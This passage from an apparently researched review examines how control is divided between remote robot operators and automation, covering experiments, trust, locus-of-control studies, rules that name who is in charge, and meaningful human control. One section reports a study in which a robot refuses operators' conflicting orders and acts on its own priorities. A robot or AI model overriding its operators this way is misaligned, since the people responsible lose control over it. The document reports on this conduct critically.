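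| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Only the result in the top row is secure. The researchers used one-sided tests, which can detect an effect only in the expected direction. With ordinary two-sided tests, the p-values would be about 0.06 for performance after a failure and 0.10 for situation awareness, both above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The workload result is weaker than reported. The paper gives a p-value of 0.056, but its test statistic corresponds to about 0.11, even with a one-sided test. Two of the 12 experiments found that workload rose strongly with automation, which could happen when a robot needs a lot of setup and monitoring.

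The method also ignores the size of effects. A small but statistically significant difference counts as much as a large one.

The best-known finding comes from six of the experiments, which compared automation that only gathered or analysed information with automation that also helped to select an action. Help with selecting an action had a correlation of −0.90 with performance after a failure, and the researchers advised keeping people involved in choosing actions if recovery is a serious concern. But only two of the six experiments measured recovery, and the researchers chose this group after seeing the overall results.

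The explanation is plausible, since people who have to choose an action must look at the situation first. It is also consistent with an experiment in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), in which a computer found and identified targets, and either the pilot or the computer made the final decision to release a weapon. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when they kept that decision.

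If the finding is right, holding formal final authority doesn't keep an operator ready to use it. An operator who approves each route the search robot proposes can still reject one, but is probably less prepared to drive when the software fails than an operator who studies the map and picks the route.

In one experiment in the meta-analysis, Li, Wickens and colleagues used a simulated robot arm. More automation was associated with better routine performance, lower workload and worse situation awareness, and all three correlations had the maximum strength of 1. This means the order of the conditions was perfectly consistent, which can happen even if the differences between them are small.

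Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict much about real work. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave unpredictably, so they would rather derive design principles from observing complex settings. Of the 18 experiments, 14 used students as participants. The three with experts showed a similar trade-off, but that is too few to be conclusive.

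### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment*, a Bar-Ilan University study set in a simulated office, found the same tension when it compared robot-initiated with human-initiated switching. It relied on operators' ratings of their own awareness, which can't account for hazards they never noticed.

In *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force*, Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues (2026) had participants strike ground targets, refuel in the air and avoid missiles in a flight simulator. Participants flew without assistance, with an autopilot they could switch on, or with an AI that recommended when it should take over. They could reject the recommendation, so they kept final authority over whether the AI took over.

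| Average | No assistance | Autopilot | AI recommends a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission performance | 64% | 81% | 89% |
| Missed strikes | 33% | 13% | 8% |
| Workload (out of 20) | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.6 |
| Alertness (out of 5) | 2.8 | 3.0 | 4.4 |

These results are encouraging because alertness rose while workload fell, but they are preliminary. The paper reports no significance tests and does not state how many people took part. Its averages are consistent with eight flights per condition, which would mean only four people. If they flew the conditions in the order listed, practice would also have improved the results with the AI.

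The study doesn't establish what happened to situation awareness, because Paul and colleagues introduce one questionnaire as a measure of awareness but label its scores as the complexity of the situation. They also report no condition in which the AI failed, so the study provides no evidence about recovery from such failures.

Research on cars suggests that automation's effect on awareness depends a lot on what drivers do with the attention they save. The review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) found that drivers of automated cars were less aware than manual drivers when they did something else. The effect on workload is less clear. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that earlier studies had mixed results on whether workload differed between partially automated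 and manual driving.

Remote robots are often automated so that their operators can attend to other tasks. An operator who supervises five search robots will know less about each than an operator who drives one. A better display can reduce that gap but probably can't remove it.

### Keeping the operator ready

The operator's readiness depends partly on practice, so a designer can have the operator drive by hand from time to time. According to the National Academies, alternating between manual and automated control has improved people's engagement and helped them keep their skills.

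The review also cites an experiment that separated the effects of how much the automation did from those of how long it was on. How much it did mainly affected operators' awareness, while how long it was on mainly affected their workload. If this holds for search robots, leaving some decisions to the operator would improve awareness more than shortening the robot's turns at driving. However, the National Academies conclude that intermediate levels of automation generally don't improve awareness enough to solve the problem.

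Who changes the level of automation also affects performance and workload. The National Academies distinguish *adaptable* automation, where the operator sets the level, from *adaptive* automation, where the system does. They cite a 2021 review by Calhoun, which found that adaptable automation generally led to better performance and lower workload, and that people preferred it. But there were few studies, and the University of Birmingham and Bar-Ilan experiments found lower workload when the software started switches. One possible reason is that operators can be too busy to change the level themselves, since both universities gave participants a second task.

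The National Academies accept that a system may have to act by itself in an emergency. Their example is software in US fighter aircraft that takes control when the plane is about to hit the ground. The software has saved several lives but might make pilots complacent. Similarly, an automatic stop at a stairwell could lead a robot's operators to watch the floor less carefully.

The National Academies point out that transparency about what a robot is doing helps only if the operator is paying attention to the system. A search robot with a failing laser therefore needs an alarm as well as a clear message.

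### A robot that can refuse commands

Kim and colleagues found only one paper in 500 that used a robot's ability to disregard human commands, so there is little evidence on how people react to it. In *Dynamic Robot Autonomy*, Schermerhorn and Scheutz (2009) tested such a robot with ten students in an imagined mission on another planet. The students had to measure rocks by finding boxes in a room and solving the multiplication problems inside them, while giving spoken orders to a robot shown on a screen. The robot had to find a place with a good signal and send the results to a spacecraft within four minutes.

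In one condition, the robot did only what the students ordered. In the other, it set each goal's priority by multiplying the goal's importance by its urgency. The urgency of obeying orders stayed constant, but finding a signal and sending the data became more urgent as time ran out. After 150 seconds the robot would start looking for a signal by itself, and from then on it could refuse conflicting orders and explain why. After 195 seconds it would start the transmission.

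Each student did three runs with each version:

| Average | Robot only follows orders | Robot can act and refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Successful transmissions (out of 3) | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Measurements completed | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Correct measurements | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Orders given | 79.9 | 54.4 |
| Robot was cooperative (1 to 9) | 4.3 | 7.0 |
| Robot acted like a team member (1 to 9) | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| Robot appeared to disobey (1 to 9) | 4.7 | 4.6 |

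Nine of the ten students gave orders that the robot refused. Yet on average they rated it no more disobedient than the robot that always obeyed, and significantly more like a member of the team.

The large difference in transmissions is partly a result of the study's design, because only one of the robots had instructions to start transmitting by itself. The improvement in accuracy is less certain. Its p-value of 0.08 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.17. The difference in cooperativeness was also not statistically significant.

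The experiment can't separate the effect of refusing orders from that of taking initiative. A robot that looked for a signal by itself but stopped when told to might have done just as well. The robot was also pursuing the right goal whenever it refused. Schermerhorn and Scheutz planned a later study of "incompetent autonomy", in which the robot's decisions would harm the mission.

The results suggest that people may accept a robot's refusal when it helps them and the robot gives a reason. An operator might react very differently if a search robot wrongly refused to drive through the plastic sheet.

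### Trust in a robot that can take control

Chiou and colleagues treat trust as the attitude that somebody or something will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. A meta-analysis they cite found that trust in robots depends most on the robot's performance, such as its reliability.

Their experiment with a simulated search robot also measured trust. Ten people used human-initiative control and ten used mixed-initiative control, in which the software could switch too. Everyone trained for 20 to 25 minutes and had to pass a driving test before doing the same mission five times. After each run, they rated six statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

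| Average rating | Human-initiative, run 1 | Run 5 | Mixed-initiative, run 1 | Run 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot | 4.35 | 4.55 | 4.60 | 4.90 |
| Trust in oneself | 4.15 | 4.70 | 3.75 | 4.50 |
| Shared understanding | 4.25 | 4.70 | 4.15 | 4.80 |

All three ratings rose under both mixed-initiative and human-initiative control, but the increases were significant only under mixed-initiative control. The averages over all five runs did not differ significantly between the two groups. The study therefore gives little reason to think that people come to trust a robot faster when it has more authority. It does show that people can trust such a robot a great deal after one run.

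Under mixed-initiative control, people who felt that they and the robot understood each other better started fewer switches (Spearman's ρ = −0.66) and finished sooner (ρ = −0.72). Understanding the robot may have helped them drive it well, or a smooth run may have made them feel that they understood it.

Chiou and colleagues measured how much people trusted the robot, not whether it deserved that trust. Their questionnaire also didn't distinguish trust in the robot's driving from trust in its decisions to switch control. An operator could reasonably think the robot drives well but takes over at the wrong moments.

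### Measuring trait locus of control

People may also differ in how willing they are to give up control. Trait locus of control, a person's general belief about whether outcomes depend on their own actions, is an obvious candidate for explaining this. Three studies of remote robots have measured it, each with a different questionnaire:

- **Rotter's scale** is the one that Takayama and colleagues used in 2011.
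- **An abbreviated Locus of Control Questionnaire** was the choice of Acharya and colleagues in 2018.
- **The Internal Control Index** asks people to rate statements and gives a total between 28 and 140, where a higher score is more internal. Chiou and colleagues used it in 2021.

All three are general measures, but a score on one can't be converted directly into a score on another.

Asiala and McCarthy (2024), in *Individual Differences and Team Qualities to Measure in a Human-AI Teaming Testbed*, recommend a different questionnaire, Spheres of Control. It has separate scales for personal goals, dealings with other people, and politics, because someone can feel in control of their own work but powerless over government. Asiala and McCarthy consider the personal and interpersonal scales most useful for research on human-AI teams.

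In one study, tennis players scored higher on the personal scale during the tennis season. If recent success can change the score, a test taken straight after a good training session may overstate how internal an operator's locus of control usually is.

### Two studies with telepresence robots

In *Assisted Driving of a Mobile Remote Presence System* (Takayama, Marder-Eppstein and colleagues, 2011), 24 adults new to the system drove a telepresence robot around an office obstacle course from their own homes or workplaces, once with assistance and once without. The assistance software simulated the result of each command. If it predicted a collision, it looked for a similar command that was safe, and if it found none, it stopped the robot.

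Takayama and colleagues report that people hit fewer obstacles with assistance but took longer. Trait locus of control and spatial ability affected their time more than the assistance did, and people with a more internal locus of control were slower.

One explanation, given by Acharya, Kunde and colleagues (2018) in *Inference of User Qualities in Shared Control*, is that people with an internal locus fought the software for control. But Chiou and colleagues report no statistically significant evidence that assistance made very internal people perform worse. Internal people could also have been slower for another reason, such as driving more carefully.

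The assistance sometimes got people stuck, and an experimenter had to move the robot by hand if it made no progress for 30 seconds. Getting stuck this way would be a problem for anyone, whatever they believed about control.

Acharya and colleagues tested two kinds of assistance on another telepresence robot. Both pushed the robot away from obstacles. A restrictive setting kept it further away, and a permissive one let the user get closer. They expected internal people to do better with the permissive setting, in which users behaved as follows:

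| Trait locus of control | Average number of commands | Commands that conflicted with the software |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly internal | 475 | 34% |
| Average | 320 | 25% |
| Strongly external | 249 | 30% |

People with an internal locus of control sent the most commands and had the highest share of conflicts, which fits the idea that they wanted more control. But people with an external locus had a higher share of conflicts than those with average scores, so conflict did not rise steadily as scores became more internal.

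The expected benefit for people with an internal locus of control was also unclear. With the permissive setting, they finished sooner but strayed further from the best path, and Acharya and colleagues concluded that their overall performance did not justify giving them more control. The clearest improvement was among 13 participants with average scores, whose conflicts fell from 190 to 78 when they switched from the restrictive to the permissive setting.

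The two studies also differ on who was slow. In the 2011 study, people with an internal locus of control were slow, while in the 2018 study, those with an external locus took longest with the restrictive setting, averaging 416 seconds. The robots, courses and questionnaires differed, so both results could be right, but a designer can't use them to predict who will be slow with a new robot.

### The link between trait and trust

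Chiou and colleagues found a correlation of −0.67 between Internal Control Index scores and trust in the robot under human-initiative control. People with a more internal score trusted the robot less. Under mixed-initiative control, they found no significant correlation.

People with an internal locus of control may feel solely responsible for the outcome, which would make them less willing to trust anyone else with the task. Under human-initiative control, they learn what the robot can do only by choosing to let it drive. Under mixed-initiative control, the software sometimes takes over anyway, so they see more of the robot's abilities.

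This is a sensible hypothesis, but the data are weak evidence for it, for several reasons.

The groups were small. With ten people, a correlation of −0.67 is compatible with a true value from close to zero to about −0.9, and one or two unusual people could have produced much of the correlation.

**The correlation may not differ between the groups.** With ten people, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.65 to be statistically significant. The paper reports no link under mixed-initiative control but doesn't give the correlation, which could have been −0.5 without reaching significance. The two groups would differ significantly only if the mixed-initiative correlation were positive, at roughly +0.2 or more. Trust also varied less in that group (a standard deviation of 0.26, compared with 0.67 in the other), which makes a correlation harder to detect.

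Chiou and colleagues list six measures of performance, workload and behaviour, and three of trust and understanding. Comparing the trait with all nine measures in both groups takes 18 tests. If the trait had no effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 60 percent chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. The p-value here was about 0.034, and a standard correction for 18 tests would require one below 0.003.

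Scores ranged from 96 to 127 on a scale from 28 to 140. Chiou and colleagues classed 16 people as strongly internal, 4 as average and none as strongly external. The correlation therefore reflects only differences between somewhat internal and very internal people.

Even if people with an internal locus of control trusted the robot less, there is no evidence that they used it less. People let the robot drive for about 80 percent of the time under human-initiative control and 77 percent under mixed-initiative control. Trait scores were not significantly related to this share, the number of switches or the completion time.

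Chiou and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small, that external scores were missing and that correlation doesn't establish cause. They call the study a starting point.

### Using the trait in selection and design

None of this supports rejecting a job applicant because of a locus of control score. An employer hiring people to supervise a robot would learn more from a simulated mission in which the robot sometimes fails. Chiou and colleagues also expect that real robot operators mostly have an internal locus of control. If so, the questionnaire would distinguish among them even less well than it does among university students and staff.

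There is also no good case yet for matching the type of robot control to whether a person has an internal or external locus of control. Kalliokoski and colleagues found no clear trait difference between people who preferred sharing control with a telepresence robot and those who preferred switching, though that study was small too.

Acharya and colleagues propose that a robot could infer an operator's locus of control from how they drive, then adjust its assistance. But a robot that can count its conflicts with the operator can respond to them directly, without inferring personality. It should also allow for the possibility that the operator is right. An operator who keeps pushing the search robot toward a plastic sheet may have a strongly internal locus of control, or may have seen that the sheet is plastic.

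If people with an internal locus of control distrust robots because they have seen too little of what robots can do, more practice with the robot driving itself might help. This practice would be worth including in training anyway, provided operators also see the robot fail.

To find out whether locus of control matters, researchers would need much larger groups that include people with an external locus. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 with 80 percent probability takes about 85 people for each kind of robot control, and comparing the correlations between two kinds would take more.

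## Rules that name who is in charge

In several sectors, a designer can't freely choose who has final authority over a remote machine, because a law or policy already names somebody. US drone rules name a pilot, Germany's remote-driving rules name a driver, and the plans for autonomous ships name a master. California puts most duties on the company, and US military policy requires that commanders and operators be able to use their judgement. None of these rules was written for a wheeled search robot in a damaged building.

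In law, final authority has mostly meant authority over other people. A pilot can refuse to take off even if a paying client insists. Most of these rules address only indirectly whether the pilot can also overrule the aircraft's software.

### Small drones

Part 107 of the US aviation rules, published in the government's online code of regulations (the eCFR), covers most commercial drones under 55 pounds. *§ 107.19 Remote pilot in command* (2016) requires each flight to have a remote pilot in command, who is "directly responsible" for the drone's operation and "the final authority" over it. The pilot must be able to direct the drone so that it complies with the rules, and must ensure that it will pose no undue hazard if they lose control of it for any reason.

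The wording of § 107.19 closely follows the rule for pilots of all aircraft, *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, also in the eCFR. That may be why § 107.19 has no provision on software that refuses a command. Its requirement that the pilot be able to direct the drone partly settles when software may refuse. Software that stops a drone at the edge of forbidden airspace helps the pilot comply, but a pilot prevented from descending to avoid a helicopter would lose an ability the rule requires.

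*§ 107.21 In-flight emergency*, in the eCFR, lets the pilot deviate from any rule in Part 107 as far as an emergency requires. A pilot might therefore have legal authority to cross a boundary that the software prevents the drone from crossing.

If the radio link fails, the pilot is still the final authority but can't give any commands. The rule makes the pilot responsible for this hazard in advance, so the important decision may be which return route to program before take-off. Part 107 also limits a pilot to one drone at a time, unless the regulator grants a waiver. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that the pilot or a network of observers must normally keep the drone in sight. If the drone stops responding and drifts toward a road, someone who can see it can still warn people.

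### Drones beyond the pilot's sight

On 7 August 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a separate set of rules, Part 108, to make longer flights routine. It sent the final version to the White House office that reviews regulations on 10 July 2026, without making the content public (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The review was still under way on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Part 108 was therefore not yet in force, and the final version may differ from the proposal.

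The proposed Part 108 rule would move duties from an individual pilot to an organisation. According to Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025), each company would have to appoint an operations supervisor responsible for overall safety, compliance and adequate staff training. Flight coordinators would oversee the flights.

This suits a delivery company whose drones mostly fly themselves, because the most important decisions come before take-off. A supervisor can ground the fleet, change the training or refuse to use an unreliable drone. But a supervisor with dozens of drones in the air can't judge each manoeuvre, so the role carries what Mavridou and colleagues call structural authority, but little authority during a flight.

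The proposal would also give some duties to people outside the company. Ryan reports that crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position electronically would sometimes have to give way to Part 108 drones. Exceptions include aircraft arriving at or leaving an airport. A pilot can give way only to a drone they know about, and a small drone is hard to see from a moving aircraft. The FAA reopened public comment on these provisions in January 2026, and the Government Accountability Office later found gaps in the FAA's planning for avoiding collisions.

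### Germany's remote drivers

Germany's remote-driving ordinance, the *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025), took effect on 1 December 2025 and expires at the end of November 2030. It covers cars, vans, buses and lorries that a person steers from outside. That person is legally the driver for as long as they control the vehicle or are required to control it. A remote driver who walks away from the screen while required to control the vehicle is therefore still the driver.

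The ordinance also settles some conflicts between people. If the vehicle is meant to let someone inside take over, using the steering wheel or pedals must switch off remote control, so the person inside prevails. If it carries passengers who aren't supposed to drive, its controls must not respond to them. Passengers still get an emergency stop button, as does the remote driver.

The rules on delay are unusually precise. The time for the picture to reach the driver's screen and the time for a command to reach the vehicle may together take 0.2 seconds. If they take longer, the driver must slow down until the vehicle covers no more ground during the delay than it would have covered in 0.2 seconds at its original speed:

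**Adjusted speed = current speed × 0.2 ÷ measured delay in seconds**

At 50 kilometres per hour, a vehicle travels 2.78 metres during a 0.2-second delay. If the delay rises to 0.25 seconds, the driver must slow to 40 kilometres per hour to keep that distance the same.

If the delay stays too long, the system repeats the calculation from the new speed. At a constant delay of 0.25 seconds, the calculated speed falls to 40, 32, 25.6 and then 20.5 kilometres per hour, and to about 5 after ten rounds. Read literally, the rule makes a constant delay bring the vehicle almost to a halt. That is cautious, but a very slow vehicle can be a hazard on a fast road, and the ordinance allows remote driving at up to 80 kilometres per hour.

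The German limit looks sensible compared with the results of an experiment in which Chen and colleagues delayed volunteers' commands. Driving first got significantly worse at delays between 0.2 and 0.3 seconds. However, they didn't count the video delay, so the limit is stricter than this comparison suggests.

If the link fails, or the remote driver is absent or ignores a warning to pay attention, the vehicle must detect this and stop in as safe a place as possible without endangering others. The software for this manoeuvre doesn't have to meet German law's requirements for automated driving. This makes remote driving possible in vehicles that can't drive themselves, but it also means that the software, the least capable controller, may take over at a difficult moment. Brettin and colleagues' simulated rear-end collisions show how such a stop could go wrong.

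The company that runs the system counts as the vehicle's keeper, meaning the person or firm that operates it at its own expense. *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, explains that the keeper is liable for accidents even when it is not at fault. An injured pedestrian can therefore claim from the company without first proving who caused the delay.

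### California's remote assistants

California regulates people who advise a vehicle as well as people who drive it. It adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, which its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The detailed duties appear in the DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a January draft that was the last revision published for comment, according to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*.

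California, like the robotaxi companies, separates remote assistance from remote driving. Its draft defines a "driver" as someone who controls the vehicle when it is not in autonomous mode. Under that definition, nobody is the driver while the software is driving, even if it is acting on a remote assistant's advice.

The assistant must still be able to immobilise the vehicle and bring it to a controlled stop in its current path. A vehicle may reject a suggested route, but presumably it may not reject a stop, because the assistant would then lack the required ability. The assistant also has to notice that a stop is necessary. A stop button would have been little use to the agent who gave a Waymo car the wrong answer about a school bus in Austin, because the agent wasn't monitoring the car afterwards.

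| | Germany, remote driver | California, remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | For the same class of vehicle, held for at least three years | Any valid driving licence |
| Place of work | Germany | Anywhere |
| Delay | 0.2 seconds, or the driver slows down | No limit, but the company reports the average and maximum |
| Training | Includes the causes and effects of delay | Separate certification for each type of request |
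| Company's other duties | Maintains the system, checks drivers' performance, stores data and commissions independent research | Explains how it assigns requests and decides how many assistants it needs |

The row on place of work draws on the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The DMV told the legislative committee that a foreign licence is valid, which lets companies employ remote staff abroad.

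California also gives authority to people outside the team. Emergency officials can declare an area off limits, and a company then has two minutes to direct its vehicles to leave. Since July 2026, companies have had to answer officials' calls within 30 seconds, with staff who know the vehicle's situation. The Assembly's overview illustrates the need for the 30-second limit with the San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025, when Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Dispatchers called the company 31 times, and one call stayed on hold for 53 minutes.

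Police can now give the company a notice when its vehicle breaks a traffic rule. But according to the overview, the notice carries no specified penalty, and it is unclear what the DMV will do with it. Naming the company at least brings the complaint to people who can change the software, which a remote assistant usually can't do.

### Ships with a master ashore

A ship's master has long had strong legal authority. The main international treaty on safety at sea forbids the owner or anyone else to stop the master from making a decision the master considers necessary for safety. When the treaty was written, it was safe to assume that the master was on board.

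The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has been preparing a code for ships that run with little or no crew. Its timetable called for a voluntary code in May 2026 and a mandatory one by July 2030, to take effect in January 2032. In September 2022, an IMO working group set out the principle that every such ship should have a human master, however autonomous it is. The master may not need to be on board, but should have the means to intervene when necessary. The group later accepted that several masters could take turns during a voyage, as long as only one is responsible at any time.

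These principles preserve the master's authority ashore, but the owner may find it easier to interfere there. An impatient owner can only call or write to a master in mid-ocean. In a control centre, the owner's managers may work in the next room and control the master's login. If they can transfer the ship to another master during a dispute, the first master will soon lose authority. A control centre therefore needs a rule on who may remove a master and when.

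Distance also makes some of the master's older duties harder to carry out. A master who can help people in distress at sea must go to them, but an uncrewed ship may have nobody to lower a boat or pull someone out of the water. The master could still send the ship to the scene, relay messages and use its lights and cameras.

If the satellite link fails, the master remains responsible but temporarily lacks the "means to intervene". For this case, the draft code provides a *fallback state*, which the ship enters when it can't continue within its planned conditions. As on land, stopping isn't always safe, so somebody has to choose the fallback for each part of the voyage beforehand.

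### Weapons and "appropriate" judgement

The current version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, dates from January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

The directive requires that both kinds allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...", but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. In Baum and Laux's terms, a human can be in the loop, on the loop, or involved only beforehand, by choosing the area, the time and the kind of target. What counts as appropriate depends on the weapon and its use. This flexibility makes sense because the directive covers both ship defences against missiles, where a person may have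 only seconds to react, and drones that search for hours. It also makes the standard hard to test, because two reviewers could disagree about the same weapon without either misreading the text.

Other provisions are more concrete. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator, and without a working link, it can only break off. A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not select new targets by itself when communications fail. Many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use in the field, though a deputy secretary can waive this in cases of urgent military need.

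A commander who launches such a weapon may know the area well but have no way to judge the particular vehicle it attacks an hour later. The commander's judgement then applies only to the launch, and what follows depends on how well the weapon's software recognises targets.

The Science Diplomat reported in November 2026 that governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November to begin developing international rules for autonomous weapons, but did not decide whether the rules would be binding.

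### Comparing the rules

| Rule | Who is named | What they must be able to do | Machines per person | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US small drones | Remote pilot in command | Direct the drone so that it complies with the rules | One, without a waiver | The drone must pose no undue hazard |
| German remote driving | Remote driver | Drive, with delay limited or speed reduced | One | The vehicle stops itself safely |
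| California remote assistance | The company, with trained assistants | Advise the vehicle and stop it | No fixed number | The software is still driving, and the company must describe how it reaches a safe stop |
| IMO principles for ships | A human master, possibly ashore | Intervene when necessary | No number in the 2022 principles | The ship enters a fallback state |
| US weapons directive | Commanders and operators | Exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force | No number | A semi-autonomous weapon may not select new targets |

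Only the German ordinance sets numerical requirements for the communication link a person needs to exercise control. An inspector can measure a delay of 0.2 seconds, but would struggle to measure whether a ship's master has the means to intervene. However, this precision means the ordinance suits only one arrangement, a single person steering a single vehicle. California's approach can cover one assistant who serves 40 cars, but that assistant may be unable to stop the right car in time.

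If the link fails, the person named under any of the five rules loses the means of control, and even the German ordinance leaves some doubt about that person's legal position. A remote driver remains the legal driver while required to control the vehicle, but the definition doesn't make clear whether someone can be required to control a vehicle that no longer receives their commands.

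## Responsibility when authority and ability are separated

A law can hold a person responsible for a remotely operated robot without giving that person the means to control it. Engineers and philosophers have tried to work out when this is fair, and a few researchers have begun to measure how much control people actually have.

### Matching authority to ability

In 2012, Flemisch and colleagues proposed a test for dividing control between people and machines. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, restate it as two limits. A party's authority should not exceed its ability, and its responsibility should not exceed its authority:

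**Ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility**

Control goes to whoever has enough ability and authority for the task. Ability here includes having enough time to act. Those who exert more control carry more of the responsibility.

The search robot at the plastic sheet can pass or fail this test, depending on how its designers divide the work:

| Allocation | Ability | Authority | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
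| Consistent | The operator can recognise plastic, and the software can detect a drop | The operator can override a stop at the sheet, and the software can stop the robot at a drop | The operator answers for pushing through, and the manufacturer for the drop sensor |
| Too much authority | The operator can't stop the robot in time | Only the operator can stop the robot | The operator answers for any fall |
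| Too much responsibility | The operator can recognise plastic, but the software can't | The software can block the robot, and the operator has no override | The operator answers if the robot fails to reach the victim |

In the second allocation, the operator has authority that is useless in practice. At one metre per second, with the delays assumed earlier, an attentive operator needs 2.1 metres to stop the robot. If a stairwell comes into view 1.5 metres ahead, the robot will fall. Limiting the speed to 0.75 metres per second would give the operator enough room to stop, which would make it fairer to hold them responsible.

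The third allocation has two faults, which an operator override would correct. The operator has to explain a failure they had no power to prevent, and the software has the authority to treat the sheet as a wall although it can't distinguish plastic from brick.

The test sets only upper limits on responsibility, so a designer could satisfy it by making nobody responsible for anything. Philosophers call the result a *responsibility gap*, a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible.

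An operator who passes the test at the start of a mission will fail it if the radio link drops. It is then fair to hold the operator responsible only for decisions made before the link dropped, such as sending the robot in.

### Tracking and tracing

The idea of *meaningful human control* is meant to close the responsibility gap. It comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where many governments agreed that people should remain in control of the use of force but had no detailed theory of what that required. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) developed one by adapting Fischer and Ravizza's work in the philosophy of free will. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, people can be responsible for an action even if earlier causes determined it, as long as they acted in a way that responds to reasons.

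Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that being in the loop isn't enough for control. Somebody who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop. Making a real difference to the outcome isn't enough either, if the person doesn't understand what the system can do. They propose two conditions instead:

- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
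- **Tracing.** Its actions can be traced back to at least one person in the chain of design and use. In the version that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give, that person must properly understand the system, both technically and morally.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare tracking to a thermometer, whose mercury responds to temperature but not to humidity. Similarly, a search robot that stops at everything its laser detects tracks only shapes. The rescuers care about whether a victim is behind the sheet and whether pushing through could hurt anyone. If those facts change but the robot's behaviour doesn't, and nobody can make it change, the robot fails the tracking condition even with an operator watching.

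Tracing can lead to someone other than the operator. An engineer who understands how the robot detects drops, and knows that lives may depend on it, could satisfy the condition, while an operator who thinks the laser can sense through plastic could not.

Tracking is less useful for deciding who is responsible. Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, reports an objection based on two meanings of "reason". A reason can be something in a person's mind, such as an intention to save a victim, or a fact, such as the victim being there. Because facts are the same for everyone, a robot that responds to the victim's presence responds equally to a reason that the operator, the commander and the manufacturer all have, so tracking can't single one of them out. The objection seems right. If so, tracking can test whether the robot behaves acceptably, but tracing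 is the test of who is responsible for its behavior.

### Four properties for designers

An engineer can't build "responsiveness to moral reasons" without something more specific to work from. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore propose four properties:

| Property | On the search robot |
|---|---|
| The system has an explicit domain in which it ought to operate, morally as well as technically | The robot is able to push through the sheet but shouldn't if somebody may be lying behind it |
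| People and software have compatible pictures of the system and its surroundings | The operator and the software agree about who is driving |
| People have the ability and authority to act on their responsibility | An operator who answers for collisions can prevent them |
| The system's actions have explicit links to people who are aware of their responsibility | A log shows who approved the route, and that person knew what they were approving |

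The second property prevents a particularly dangerous mistake, in which the software has handed over control but the operator thinks it is still driving. The fourth has to work both when a decision is made and after an accident. Whoever sets the sensitivity of the drop sensor should know at the time that the decision has moral consequences, and after a fall, an investigator should be able to find that decision and the person who made it.

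Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider all four properties necessary but not sufficient for meaningful human control. Each is a matter of degree, and the paper doesn't establish how much of each is enough. Control also doesn't make a system ethical, since people can use a robot they fully control to do something terrible.

The first property may be hardest to achieve where rescue robots work. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024) object in *Human control of AI systems* that designers can specify the right conditions only as far as they can foresee them, and that complex environments contain many unknowns. For example, a designer who lists smoke, stairs and hanging plastic could still miss another condition in the building.

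Adjustable autonomy, in which the split between operator and robot changes as they work, might help when authority and ability are separated. In *Let Me Take Over*, Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021) argue that it can put meaningful human control into practice because its designers have to decide which parts of the robot's autonomy can change, in what circumstances, and what the operator must know and be able to do. Designers of a robot with one fixed mode can more easily leave these questions unanswered.

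That is a good argument for making the decisions explicit, but a designer can build a switch without thinking them through. The University of Birmingham's software had adjustable autonomy, yet it could take control from people who had stopped to read a hazard sign. Its tracking was poor in that situation because it measured people's progress but not their reasons for stopping.

### The moral crumple zone

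The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The blame placed on that person protects the reputation of the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. The person is usually the nearest operator, whose last action is much easier to find than a design decision made years before.

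Tsamados and colleagues describe two accidents, at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and on an Air France flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, in which the operators could neither work out why their systems had failed nor see how to recover. An investigation that stopped at "operator error" in either case would have missed why the operators were helpless.

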